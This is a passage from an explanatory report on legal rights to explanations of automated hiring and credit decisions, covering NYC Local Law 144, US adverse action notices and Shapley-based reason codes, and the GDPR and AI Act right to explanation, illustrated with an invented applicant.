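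The department's claim about non-compliance is weak, and the students' results were inconclusive, because an outsider cannot tell an employer that ignores the law from one that has no tool. *Null Compliance* describes the department as lacking the power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. The department, unlike an applicant, could ask an employer how much weight it gives a score and request records to support the answer.

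### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026 under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists the department's early actions under Levine, including a lawsuit against a delivery company over pay and a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that charged job seekers illegal fees. None of the actions on the April list concerned Local Law 144.

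Enforcement may increase. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws. A month later, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) noted that the department had gained money, staff and a data analysis division, and advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. *Local Law 25 of 2026* also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. The extra staff would help most if the department reversed its decision not to look for violations on its own.

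### What a missing notice tells a candidate

A missing notice is very weak evidence that an employer doesn't use AI. Suppose that 134 of the 267 employers with New York openings, about half, were using a scoring tool. If those 134 included the 12 with visible notices, then 122 of the other 255 were also using one. Finding no notice would lower the chance that a given employer used a tool from 50% to 48%. The actual share of employers using these tools is unknown, but with so few notices the change would be small for most plausible values.

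An applicant can sometimes narrow down the explanations. Suppose Leila lives in the city, applies for a job at the bank's New York office, and is rejected after three days. To notify her by email, the bank would have had to wait ten business days before scoring her. So if the careers page and the job posting also had no notice before then, either the bank did not use a covered tool on her or it broke the law. She can't tell which, because only the bank knows how much weight it gave the score.

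Finding a notice is much more informative than finding none, since few employers would say they use a covered tool if they didn't. If Leila finds none, she can ask the bank whether any software scored or ranked her application. This is better than asking whether it uses a tool covered by Local Law 144, because a bank that has decided the law doesn't cover its product could honestly answer no.

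## Reasons for refusal in credit

People turned down by a US lender can learn something about why, even if they don't suspect that software was involved. Congress added a duty to explain refusals to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, and lenders comply by sending a letter called an adverse action notice. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe two purposes of this duty. Legislators expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain themselves, and the reasons were also meant to help applicants correct errors or improve a weak record.

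### What the lender must send

Suppose Leila applies for a car loan and the lender refuses. The lender must notify her within 30 days of receiving her complete application. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, it can either include its specific reasons or tell her that she has a right to request them. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, the lender cannot give "internal standards" or a failing score as a reason.

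The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, says in its official commentary (*Comment for 1002.9*) that the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. The lender cannot leave out a principal reason because it looks odd, so if the age of the car counted against Leila, the notice must include it. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender can list a factor such as "length of residence" without explaining how or why it hurt her.

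Where both software and a person assess applications, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the applicant is refused because of a credit score, the lender must name factors from the score. If the applicant passes that stage and a loan officer then refuses the application, the lender must name what the officer reviewed. If the score is too borderline to decide the application and the officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from both stages.

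The Fair Credit Reporting Act adds duties when the lender relies on a consumer report, which is information about a person supplied by a reporting agency such as Equifax. The lender must name the agency, give its contact details and tell Leila that she can get a free copy of her file and dispute errors in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score, who provided it, and up to four key factors that lowered it (or five, if the number of recent credit checks is one of them).

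Those key factors explain the credit score, and the CFPB does not accept them as a substitute for the lender's own reasons. Leila may therefore get two different lists. Late payments might have lowered her score, while the lender refused her because of her income.

A borrower's rights can depend on how the lender obtained a piece of information. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives rental history as an example. If the record came from a reporting agency, the lender must name that agency, but if the borrower uploaded it, there is no agency to name.

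### Reasons from a scorecard

Many lenders use a scorecard, which awards points for each factor in an applicant's record and compares the total with a pass mark. The CFPB describes two acceptable ways of choosing the reasons for a refusal from a scorecard. The lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

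In this invented example, the pass mark is 180 and Leila gets 150:

| Factor | Leila | Average, just passed | Points lost | Average, all applicants | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 40 | 45 | 5 | 62 | 22 |
| Use of card limits | 20 | 42 | 22 | 45 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 40 | 15 | 38 | 13 |
| Recent credit applications | 30 | 32 | 2 | 48 | 18 |
| Time in job | 35 | 25 | −10 | 30 | −5 |
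| Total | 150 | 184 | 34 | 223 | 73 |

If the lender gives two reasons, one is use of card limits under both comparisons. The other is length of credit history under the first comparison and late payments under the second. Leila's late payments don't stand out in the first comparison because people who only just pass tend to have some too. With four reasons, the lender would name the same factors either way, but in a different order.

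### Reasons from a machine-learning model

In a machine-learning model, unlike a scorecard, the effect of one factor can depend on the others. Heavy card use, for example, might matter much more for someone with a short credit history. The lender then needs a rule for dividing the joint effect between the two factors.

One such rule is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposed a version for adverse action notices. The bank later applied for a patent on the procedure.

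The lender starts with the profile of an approved applicant, called the reference. It replaces the reference's factors with Leila's, one at a time, and records how much each replacement raises the predicted risk. The increase can depend on which factors the lender has already replaced, so the lender averages it over every possible order. The factors with the largest averages become the reasons for refusal.

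Shanklin and colleagues give an example that could describe Leila. Risk is measured in log odds, the logarithm of the odds of default. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, whatever else is in the record. A short credit history and high card use add 4, but only when they occur together. (These numbers are much larger than real ones would usually be.)

If the reference has a long history and low card use, switching to Leila's short history adds 0 when card use is still low and 4 when it is already high. Each case occurs in half of the possible orders, so short history gets an average of 2. High card use also gets 2, for the same reason. Late payments and recent applications rank highest.

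But the lender could have chosen a different reference. The model penalises only the combination, so it gives the same score to an otherwise identical person who has just one of the two problems. The table shows what happens to Leila's reasons with each reference:

| Factor | Reference has neither problem | Reference has a short history | Reference has high card use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
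| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| High card use | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Top two reasons | Late payments, recent applications | Card use, late payments | Credit history, late payments |

The choice of reference matters most if there is a mistake in the data. Suppose the lender has the wrong limit for one of Leila's cards, which makes her card use look high. Correcting the limit would reduce her risk by 4, more than fixing either reason in the first column. Yet with that reference, the notice would give her no cause to check her card limits.

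Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone would solve this problem, but it could miss factors that overlap. If a model applies a penalty when *either* of two credit problems is present, and Leila has both, fixing just one makes no difference. Neither would be listed as a reason, even though together they may have caused the refusal.

### How often the reference changes the reasons

Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference close to the pass mark, because the applicant wants to know where she fell short of approval. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although the example in the 2022 paper uses a much stronger profile. I expect most applicants would find the closer comparison more useful, but using one still leaves the lender a lot of choice.

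Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, tested how much it matters which approved applicants a declined applicant is compared with. They ran five simulations, each with 300,000 artificial credit records, and set the cut-off to decline the riskiest 20% of applicants. In each simulation, they compared each of 400 declined applicants with 50 people who had only just passed. They first picked the 50 at random from that group, then picked the 50 whom the model treated as most similar to the applicant.

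The choice of reference affected the leading reason for refusal much more than the model's errors did. Changing the reference changed the leading reason for 32% of the declined applicants. Keeping the same references but replacing the trained model with the true formula for default risk changed it for only about 7%.

Both groups were people who had only just passed the cut-off, one of the comparisons the CFPB describes. Two lenders with identical models could therefore give the same person different leading reasons, and each would have a good argument that it had complied. However, the 32% figure comes from simulated data and concerns only the first reason. A notice listing four reasons would probably change less, because the simulation had only six groups of factors.

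In the most pronounced case, the applicant had an account more than 90 days past due and was using 53% of a $30,809 credit limit. Compared with the random group, late payments contributed 1.87 to the gap in log odds, while card use contributed a slightly negative amount. Everyone in the similar group had also paid late, but on average they used only 27% of their limits. Compared with this group, card use contributed 1.14 and late payments 0.61.

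There is no agreed test for which explanation is more accurate. One test keeps only the named factors and checks whether the model still gives the same result. Another removes the named factors and checks whether the result changes. Suppose a model refuses anyone with either late payments or a short history, and Leila has both. An explanation that names only late payments would do well on the first test and badly on the second. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and conclude that the choice of test has to depend on what the explanation is for.

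### Can applicants make sense of the reasons?

The same simulated applicant shows how an accurate reason can mislead. Her oldest account was more than 24 years old, and the model lowered her score because her credit history was long. Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately built in a rule that made newer files less risky when card use was high. Compared with the random group, the length of her history was the second-largest reason for her low score, so a notice could have listed "length of credit history". Almost anybody would take that to mean that her history was too short.

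Real lenders may not have a rule like that. But complex models can learn unexpected combinations, and the CFPB's comments don't require the lender to say in which direction a factor counted.

A reason is also a poor guide to what the applicant should do next, because it doesn't include how far she would have to reduce her card balances or whether doing so would be enough. A factor can contribute a lot to the score without adding much information about her. In the simulation, card use and related information accounted for 0.42 of the average gap of 1.48 between declined applicants and the random group. Once everything else in the record was known, that information raised the true log odds of default by only 0.19 on average, because other entries already showed much of the same financial stress.

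### What the notice leaves out

The notice gives Leila part of the last of the four facts she might need. It names some factors, usually without the data behind them. If the lender used a consumer report, she can fill some of the gaps by getting her file from the agency and checking it for mistakes. That makes the notice more useful than the two-sentence email the bank sent her about the job.

The lender does not have to tell the applicant that it used AI or any other software. A stated reason such as "length of residence" could come from a scorecard, a neural network or a loan officer. The rule about combined systems controls which factors the lender can name, but it doesn't require the lender to say which stage each factor came from.

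If the lender discloses a credit score, Leila at least knows that a score played some part, and who provided it. But the lender may feed that score into its own model, along with her income and the loan details. The lender does not have to name that model, its version or its developer.

From January 2027, Colorado's disclosure law will fill some of these gaps for people refused a new bank account as well as those refused a loan, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

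### The underwriting system in mortgage data

Another possible source for mortgage applicants is the application data that the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires most mortgage lenders to report to the government. Since 2018, this data has included the name of any automated underwriting system the lender used and the system's result. The best-known systems are Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter and Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are the two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders.

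The government publishes a version of the data with one row for each application. To protect applicants' privacy, the CFPB decided in December 2018 to leave out or simplify some of the fields:

| What the lender reports | In the public data? |
|---|---|
| Name of the underwriting system | Yes, as a standard code |
| The system's result | No |
| Applicant's credit score | No |
| Credit scoring model | Yes, as a standard code |
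| Reasons for refusal | Yes, as standard codes |
| Lender and census tract | Yes |
| Loan amount | Yes, rounded |
| Property address and application date | No |

If Leila were refused a mortgage, she could wait for that year's data and look for a row that matched her lender, neighbourhood, income and loan amount. If only one row matched, she would probably learn which underwriting system the lender had used. She would not learn whether the system had recommended approval, so she couldn't tell whether the lender had followed or overruled it. The same gap makes it hard for outside researchers to separate the system's effect from the lender's.

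The definition also covers only tools developed by companies that package mortgages for investors, or by federal agencies that insure or guarantee mortgages. A lender that buys a machine-learning model from an ordinary vendor may therefore have nothing to report in this field. When a lender types in the name of a system that isn't on the standard list, the public sees only "other". Many small lenders are exempt from reporting the field, and car loans and credit cards have no similar public record.

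### The withdrawn circulars and the 2026 rule

In May 2022, the CFPB (2022) stated in Circular 2022-03 that a model's complexity did not excuse a lender from explaining a refusal. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, summarised the circular as requiring precise reasons even when the lender could not identify them from its model. In effect, lenders could not lawfully use a model to refuse credit if they could not explain its refusals.

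Regulation B includes a sample notice with 23 common reasons for refusal and one open-ended option, according to JD Supra. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) states that lenders cannot tick the closest item if it does not accurately and specifically describe their reason.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 in a Federal Register (2025) notice, along with dozens of other documents, including a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring. For the withdrawals as a whole, it said that it wanted to issue guidance only when necessary and when it reduced the burden on businesses, and that it was cutting back its own enforcement. It did not explain what, if anything, was wrong with the two credit circulars. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and left open whether it would reissue some guidance.

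Lenders must still give specific, accurate reasons. The circulars interpreted this requirement, which comes from the act, Regulation B and the official comments, all of which are still in force. But a lender now has less reason to expect the CFPB to pursue it over a vague notice.

The CFPB changed Regulation B in 2026, but not its notice requirements. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, a final rule issued on 22 April removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful for its effects even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. The rule also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the CFPB adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule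 took effect on 21 July. A separate rule, covered by KPMG (2026), reduced the data that lenders must collect on small business loans.

Removing the effects test makes an accurate notice less useful to some applicants. Suppose Leila's notice names a factor that is neutral on its face but excludes far more women than men. Previously, she could have cited Regulation B to argue that this was discrimination. The CFPB now says the act doesn't allow such claims.

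Consumer advocates doubt that other bank regulators will fill the gap. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The group said the guidance ignored the fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons.

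### How lenders can avoid giving useful reasons

The most visible problem is that some reasons are broad enough to apply to nearly anyone. A phrase like "insufficient credit profile" gives Leila nothing to check. The lender's method can also make reasons vague. Lenders that use Shapley values often combine related data into one factor before calculating the reasons. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a group for card borrowing does not show whether the problem was a high balance, a low limit or the ratio between them. Leila would need that detail to spot an error in one of those figures.

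A lender could also choose the method that produces the most acceptable reasons. Leila's three sets of reasons all came from the same model and record, so a lender that disliked one set could pick another reference and still defend the arithmetic. The rules prohibit leaving out a principal reason, but they don't fully specify which reasons are principal. In the worst case, a lender might give a harmless reason to hide discrimination.

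Leila couldn't detect this from one notice. She might spot a reason that contradicts her credit file, such as late payments when she has always paid on time, but a selective reason can be true. A regulator would have a better chance, because it could ask for the model and the reference, recalculate the reasons for many applicants and check whether the lender's choices followed a consistent rule.

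Some people never receive a notice because the lender never formally refuses them. Many lenders let people check whether they are likely to qualify before they apply. If the lender looks at someone's information and says it would not approve a loan, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) treats this as a refusal and requires a notice. If the lender instead tells them what terms they could get and how to apply, it can treat the exchange as an inquiry, which requires no notice. Someone who is shown only a small, expensive loan may give up and never learn why.

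A lender also doesn't have to send a notice if the applicant expressly withdraws, although it must keep the records. An employee who suggests that Leila withdraw before a decision may be trying to spare her a refusal, but if she withdraws, she gets no reasons.

The 2026 rule makes it easier to discourage people at this stage. The ban now focuses on statements that show an intention to discriminate, and the Federal Register (2026) limits "statements" to spoken or written words and visual images, so a decision about where to advertise or open a branch does not count. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, notes that the old protections had stopped lenders from choosing to avoid Black communities in their marketing and branch locations. If marketing software never selects someone for an offer, that person has not applied for anything and has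 no refusal to ask about.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued over the rule on 29 October 2026. They are asking a federal court in Massachusetts to block all three changes. The lawsuit does not concern the duty to give reasons, so its outcome will not change the notices.

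## The European right to an explanation

A US lender must tell rejected applicants why it refused them, or at least that they can ask for the reasons. In the European Union, people usually have to know to ask, but they can ask employers and public agencies as well as lenders. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since May 2018, lets people demand a copy of the data an organisation holds about them and, for some automated decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved".

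Legal scholars argued for years over whether that phrase entitles a person to know why a system refused them, or only how the system works in general. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered most of that question in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month.

### The disputed wording

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make them only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person get a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

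Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to tell people about such decisions in advance, including the logic involved and the likely consequences. Article 15 lets people request this information later and describes it in the same words.

The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the suitable safeguards. Recitals give the reasons for a law. Courts use them to interpret its articles, but a recital cannot create a right by itself.

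### Four positions on the right

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman began the debate in 2016 with *European Union Regulations on Algorithmic Decision-Making and a "Right to Explanation"*. They argued that the GDPR would in effect let people ask for an explanation of an algorithm's decision about them, and that computer scientists should therefore design models that people can interpret. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) gives the legal reasoning for this view. On this reasoning, people have a right to know the logic of the processing, so knowing it is one of the "legitimate interests" that Article 22 tells organisations to safeguard. Recital 71 suggests that legislators meant these safeguards to include an explanation.

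Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi disagreed in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* (2017). They separated explanations of how a system works from explanations of a specific decision. An organisation gives the Article 13 notice before it has decided anything, so the notice can only describe the system. Since Article 15 has the same wording and refers to "envisaged" consequences, they concluded that it entitles people to no more than the notice does. The drafting history supported them, because the European Parliament had proposed putting a right to an explanation in a binding article, but the final text left it in the recital.

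The sceptics read the GDPR as giving people only a "right to be informed" about the system. *The Seven Sins of Personal-Data Processing Systems under GDPR* (2019) lists other obstacles the sceptics saw: a person would have to show that the decision had significant consequences, wait until it had been made, and explicitly opt out of automated decisions.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if the person can do something with it, such as contest the decision. They also rejected the split between system and decision, because somebody who knows exactly how a model works and what data went in can work out why it gave the result it did.

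That last argument holds for the credit scorecard in the previous section. With the points table and her own record, Leila could calculate her score of 150 and see where she lost points. The same argument is much weaker for the language model that scored her CV, because a complete account of that model would be billions of numbers that nobody can follow by hand. But the argument about usefulness doesn't depend on the type of model, and is close to the one the Court later adopted.

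Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale thought both sides were overestimating the value of the right. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), they pointed out that the right, if it existed, would cover few decisions and leave all the work to the individual, who would have to notice the decision, request an explanation, understand it and then pursue a complaint. Most people have neither the time nor the expertise to do this. An explanation of one person's decision also can't show that a system treats a whole group badly. They preferred duties that organisations must meet without being asked, such as assessing a system's impact before using it.

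The UK focus groups and the pymetrics records support much of this. But an impact assessment would probably not have caught the misread date on Leila's CV. She is the person most likely to notice that mistake, if someone shows it to her.

### "With this income you would have been accepted"

Wachter and Mittelstadt then looked for something that organisations could provide whether or not the law required it. With the computer scientist Chris Russell, they proposed counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A counterfactual explanation tells a person what would have had to be different for her to get the result she wanted. It is meant to help her understand the decision, contest it, or get a better result next time, and the organisation does not have to describe its model.

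To find one, the organisation searches for an imaginary record that is as close as possible to the person's real record but gets the desired result. If *x* is the real record, *x′* the imaginary one, *f* the model and *y′* the desired score, the search minimises

λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first part is large when the imaginary record misses the desired score. The second measures how far the imaginary record is from the real one. The organisation raises λ, the weight on the first part, until the score is close enough. To measure the distance, it divides the change in each factor by how much that factor typically varies between people, then adds up the results. Without the division, a change of €1,000 in income would count a thousand times as much as a change of one year in a job. Adding up the changes also favours answers that alter only a few factors.

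In the invented machine-learning model from the previous section, late payments added 3 to Leila's log odds of default, and a short credit history combined with high card use added 4. Suppose she was 3.5 over the maximum for a loan. Without the late payments she would still have been 0.5 over, but with low card use she would have got the loan. If the lender told her this, she would have a reason to check her card limits, where the mistake was.

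A longer credit history would also have got her the loan, though, and the lender could choose to mention only that. She can't lengthen her history, and she would see nothing to check. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) makes this kind of objection to explanations calculated after a decision. An organisation whose interests conflict with the recipient's can pick whichever explanation suits it, and the recipient can't tell from a single answer whether it is true.

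For the job application, a counterfactual could be very effective. If the bank told Leila that she would have passed the cut-off of 60 with two years in her last job, she would know at once that something was wrong, because she had worked there for five.

### When a score counts as a decision

The GDPR's condition that a decision be solely automated seemed to exclude credit scoring. The credit agency only calculates a score, and when the bank refuses a loan, an employee often approves the refusal. The bank may also not know how the agency calculated the score.

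A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, what data it had used to score her and how it had weighed them. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The regional data protection authority took no action against SCHUFA, so she sued the authority, and a court in Wiesbaden referred the case to the Court of Justice.

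On 7 December 2023 the Court ruled in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court reasoned that SCHUFA's interpretation would leave a gap in the applicant's protection, because the agency would owe her no explanation and the bank, which might owe her one, would not have the information.

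The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies without the person having to invoke it. This removed one obstacle the sceptics had raised, that people would first have to opt out.

The "draws strongly" test makes it less useful for an organisation to have a person rubber-stamp the software's scores. If the bank's recruiters rejected nearly everyone the software scored below 60, it should not matter much that a recruiter clicked the button. But Leila would need to know how often recruiters overruled the score, and only the bank has those figures. The bank could also argue that its case is different because SCHUFA was an independent agency that decided for itself how to use people's data, while a hiring vendor usually processes CVs on the employer's instructions. In that arrangement the bank is the "controller", the GDPR's term for the organisation that decides why and how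 to use the data, and Leila should send her request there.

### The €10 phone contract

The second case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a woman known in the judgment as CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), a credit assessment company, had rated her as not creditworthy enough to pay €10 a month.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her meaningful information about the logic behind her score. D&B went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her more. It had sent her a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that this wasn't enough for her to understand the score, and that D&B had broken the law.

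CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying that D&B had met its obligations, even though D&B had told her nothing new since the ruling. She sued again. The Vienna court noticed that the information D&B had sent CK showed her to have very good credit, while the assessment behind the phone company's refusal had found her unable to afford the phone.

The Vienna judge appointed an expert to say what D&B should disclose. The expert's list included:

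- the personal data that D&B had used, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that D&B had given her on each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value
- other scores produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer

The Court of Justice instead found that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced for them. Even if the model is complicated, the organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A formula alone does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed account of every step, because most people could not understand either.

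The Court suggested that the Vienna judge could accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. If the judge confirmed that D&B had sent CK a good score while the operator had used a poor one, the Court also required D&B to explain the discrepancy.

The judges reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles did, that people have a right to contest automated decisions and can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons. The Court also treated recital 71 as evidence of what Article 15 means, which the sceptics had resisted. It rejected their main claim, that people could learn only about the system in general.

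The right is narrow, however. The ruling covers only decisions that are solely automated and have significant effects, so an organisation can still try to escape it by showing that a person took part. The Court also left open how detailed an explanation must be. The judgment requires enough detail for the person to understand which of her data the organisation used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand "how they have been used", but the release is not binding.

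An organisation can no longer refuse to explain a decision simply by citing a trade secret. If it believes an explanation would reveal one, or would expose other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Referring the matter to an authority or court seems a sensible compromise, since an authority can check a formula that would mean nothing to CK. Its weakness is that somebody has to bring the dispute to the authority. CK did, and more than five years after she first won in court, her case went back to Vienna for a judge to decide what D&B had to tell her.

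### Making a request

If Leila had applied to the bank's office in Vienna, she could send her request by email, without using a special form or giving a reason. In October 2023, in a case about a dental patient's records, the Court of Justice confirmed that people are entitled to a free first copy of their data even if they want it for a lawsuit.

She would do better to list what she wants than to ask for "my data". Most of the items do not depend on whether the decision was solely automated:

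| What Leila asks for | What the bank owes her | Only for solely automated decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| The data about her | A copy, which should include the "five months" and her score of 54 | No |
| Where the bank got data that she did not supply | Any information it has about the source | No |
| Who received her data | The recipients' names, which should include the vendor | No |
| Whether software made the decision | Confirmation, if the decision was solely automated | Yes |
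| Why she scored 54 | An explanation of the procedure and principles applied | Yes |
| The product's version and settings | Nothing expressly | Not applicable |

An organisation must name the actual recipients of a person's data if the person asks, unless it cannot identify them or the request is clearly unfounded or excessive. The Court of Justice ruled this in January 2023 in a case against the Austrian postal service, which had told a customer only the categories of company that received his data. Under the GDPR, recipients include companies that process data on the organisation's behalf. So Leila could learn the name of the hiring vendor, and perhaps the developer of the language model that received her CV, without proving anything about how the bank made its decision.

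The bank can ask for proof of identity if it reasonably doubts that the request is hers, since someone else could use her name to get her data. In a 2019 experiment, the Oxford researcher James Pavur sent requests in his fiancée's name, with her permission. About a quarter of the 83 companies that held data about her handed it over after weak checks or none.

The bank then has one month to reply. It can take two more months if the request is complex, but it must tell her so within the first month. If it refuses, it must give its reasons and tell her that she can complain to the data protection authority, go to court, or do both. Once she has the record, she can have the five months corrected to five years, although the GDPR does not clearly oblige the bank to reconsider a job application that it rejected lawfully.

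### What people receive

Many requests for personal data fail before a company has to explain an algorithm. For *How Do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?* (2020), Jacob Kröger, Jens Lindemann and Dominik Herrmann three times between 2015 and 2019 posed as ordinary users and asked the companies behind 225 mobile apps popular in Germany for copies of their own personal data. Depending on the round, the companies fulfilled between 15% and 53% of the requests, and 19% to 26% were unreachable or never replied. Between 7% and 13% of the responses contained deceptive or misleading statements. The success rate fell between the GDPR's start in 2018 and the last round.

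App makers do not usually decide who gets a job, and a bank's legal department is probably better prepared to answer such requests. But these requests were only for data, which is easier to provide than an explanation.

In *Explaining Automated Decision-Making* (2022), Jacob Dexe, Ulrik Franke and colleagues tested requests for information about the logic behind automated decisions. Volunteers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden asked their insurers, 26 companies in all, how they had priced the volunteers' policies. The responses varied, and many had omissions. The researchers suggested that translation was part of the problem, because the word for "meaningful" differs between language versions of the GDPR. In the D&B case, the Court noted that the Dutch word is closer to "useful" and the Romanian to "relevant", and ruled that the meanings complement each other, so an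 explanation should satisfy them all.

A full reply can still be of little use. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) showed data protection lawyers several explanations of a credit decision, produced with standard technical methods, and asked whether they would meet the GDPR's requirements. The lawyers found the explanations hard to understand and thought they left out necessary information. A refused borrower probably has little chance of understanding an explanation that these specialists struggle with.

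All of this research was done before or around the time of the D&B judgment, so companies may have improved their explanations since. The judgment does not address slow or missing replies, which were the more basic problem in the app study.

### The defence that a human took part

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola tested the right to an explanation in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Most of them worked in the UK. Some wanted to know how the apps assigned rides, set fares and scored drivers for suspected fraud. Others, who had lost their accounts after Uber accused them of fraud, wanted to know what they were supposed to have done.

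Uber argued that people had made the decisions to dismiss the drivers. Its software flagged suspicious patterns, then a specialist team investigated, and two employees had to agree before Uber closed an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's argument, so the drivers had no right to an explanation of the logic behind the decisions. But the court ordered Ola to explain an automated system that docked drivers' earnings.

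The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement in the dismissals was much more than symbolic, because the company had said too little about what the reviewers knew and did. The court also found that the systems for allocating rides and setting fares affected drivers significantly enough to require an explanation, as did Ola's fraud scores and earnings profiles. It gave little weight to the companies' claims of trade secrecy. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it had still not given two of the dismissed drivers an adequate explanation.

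The two courts disagreed mainly about evidence. The District Court accepted the existence of a review procedure as enough, while the Court of Appeal asked whether the review could have changed the decision. The Court of Appeal's approach fits the guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, which says the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data; otherwise the organisation has fabricated human involvement.

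The Court of Appeal also expected Uber to prove its case, which mattered because the drivers could not have shown what two employees had read on a screen. But the drivers got this far only with the help of a union and a campaign group, and after about three years of litigation. If the bank tells Leila in one sentence that a recruiter reviewed her application, she has to decide whether a similar challenge is worthwhile. The UK regulator's findings about employers suggest that the bank's statement will often be wrong even when the bank believes it.

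### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives people a second way to get an explanation, even if the decision was not solely automated. According to the text of Article 86 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a person can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

She has the right if the deployer relied on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III to the act, other than a system for critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for recruitment and for assessing creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits. The decision must also affect her significantly, in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. If the recruiter had considered the score of 54 while reading Leila's CV, the bank might not have to explain the system's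 logic to her under the GDPR, but it would have to explain under Article 86 what part the score had played. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so after the D&B judgment it is mainly useful for decisions in which a human took part.

In July 2026 EU legislators postponed many of the act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Those sections contain the classification rules, the technical requirements, and the duties of developers and deployers, including the notice duty in Article 26. The omnibus does not amend or postpone Article 86, which is in Chapter IX and has applied since 2 August 2026, the act's general start date. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a summary by the think tank Future of Privacy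 Forum, confirms that the general start date is unchanged.

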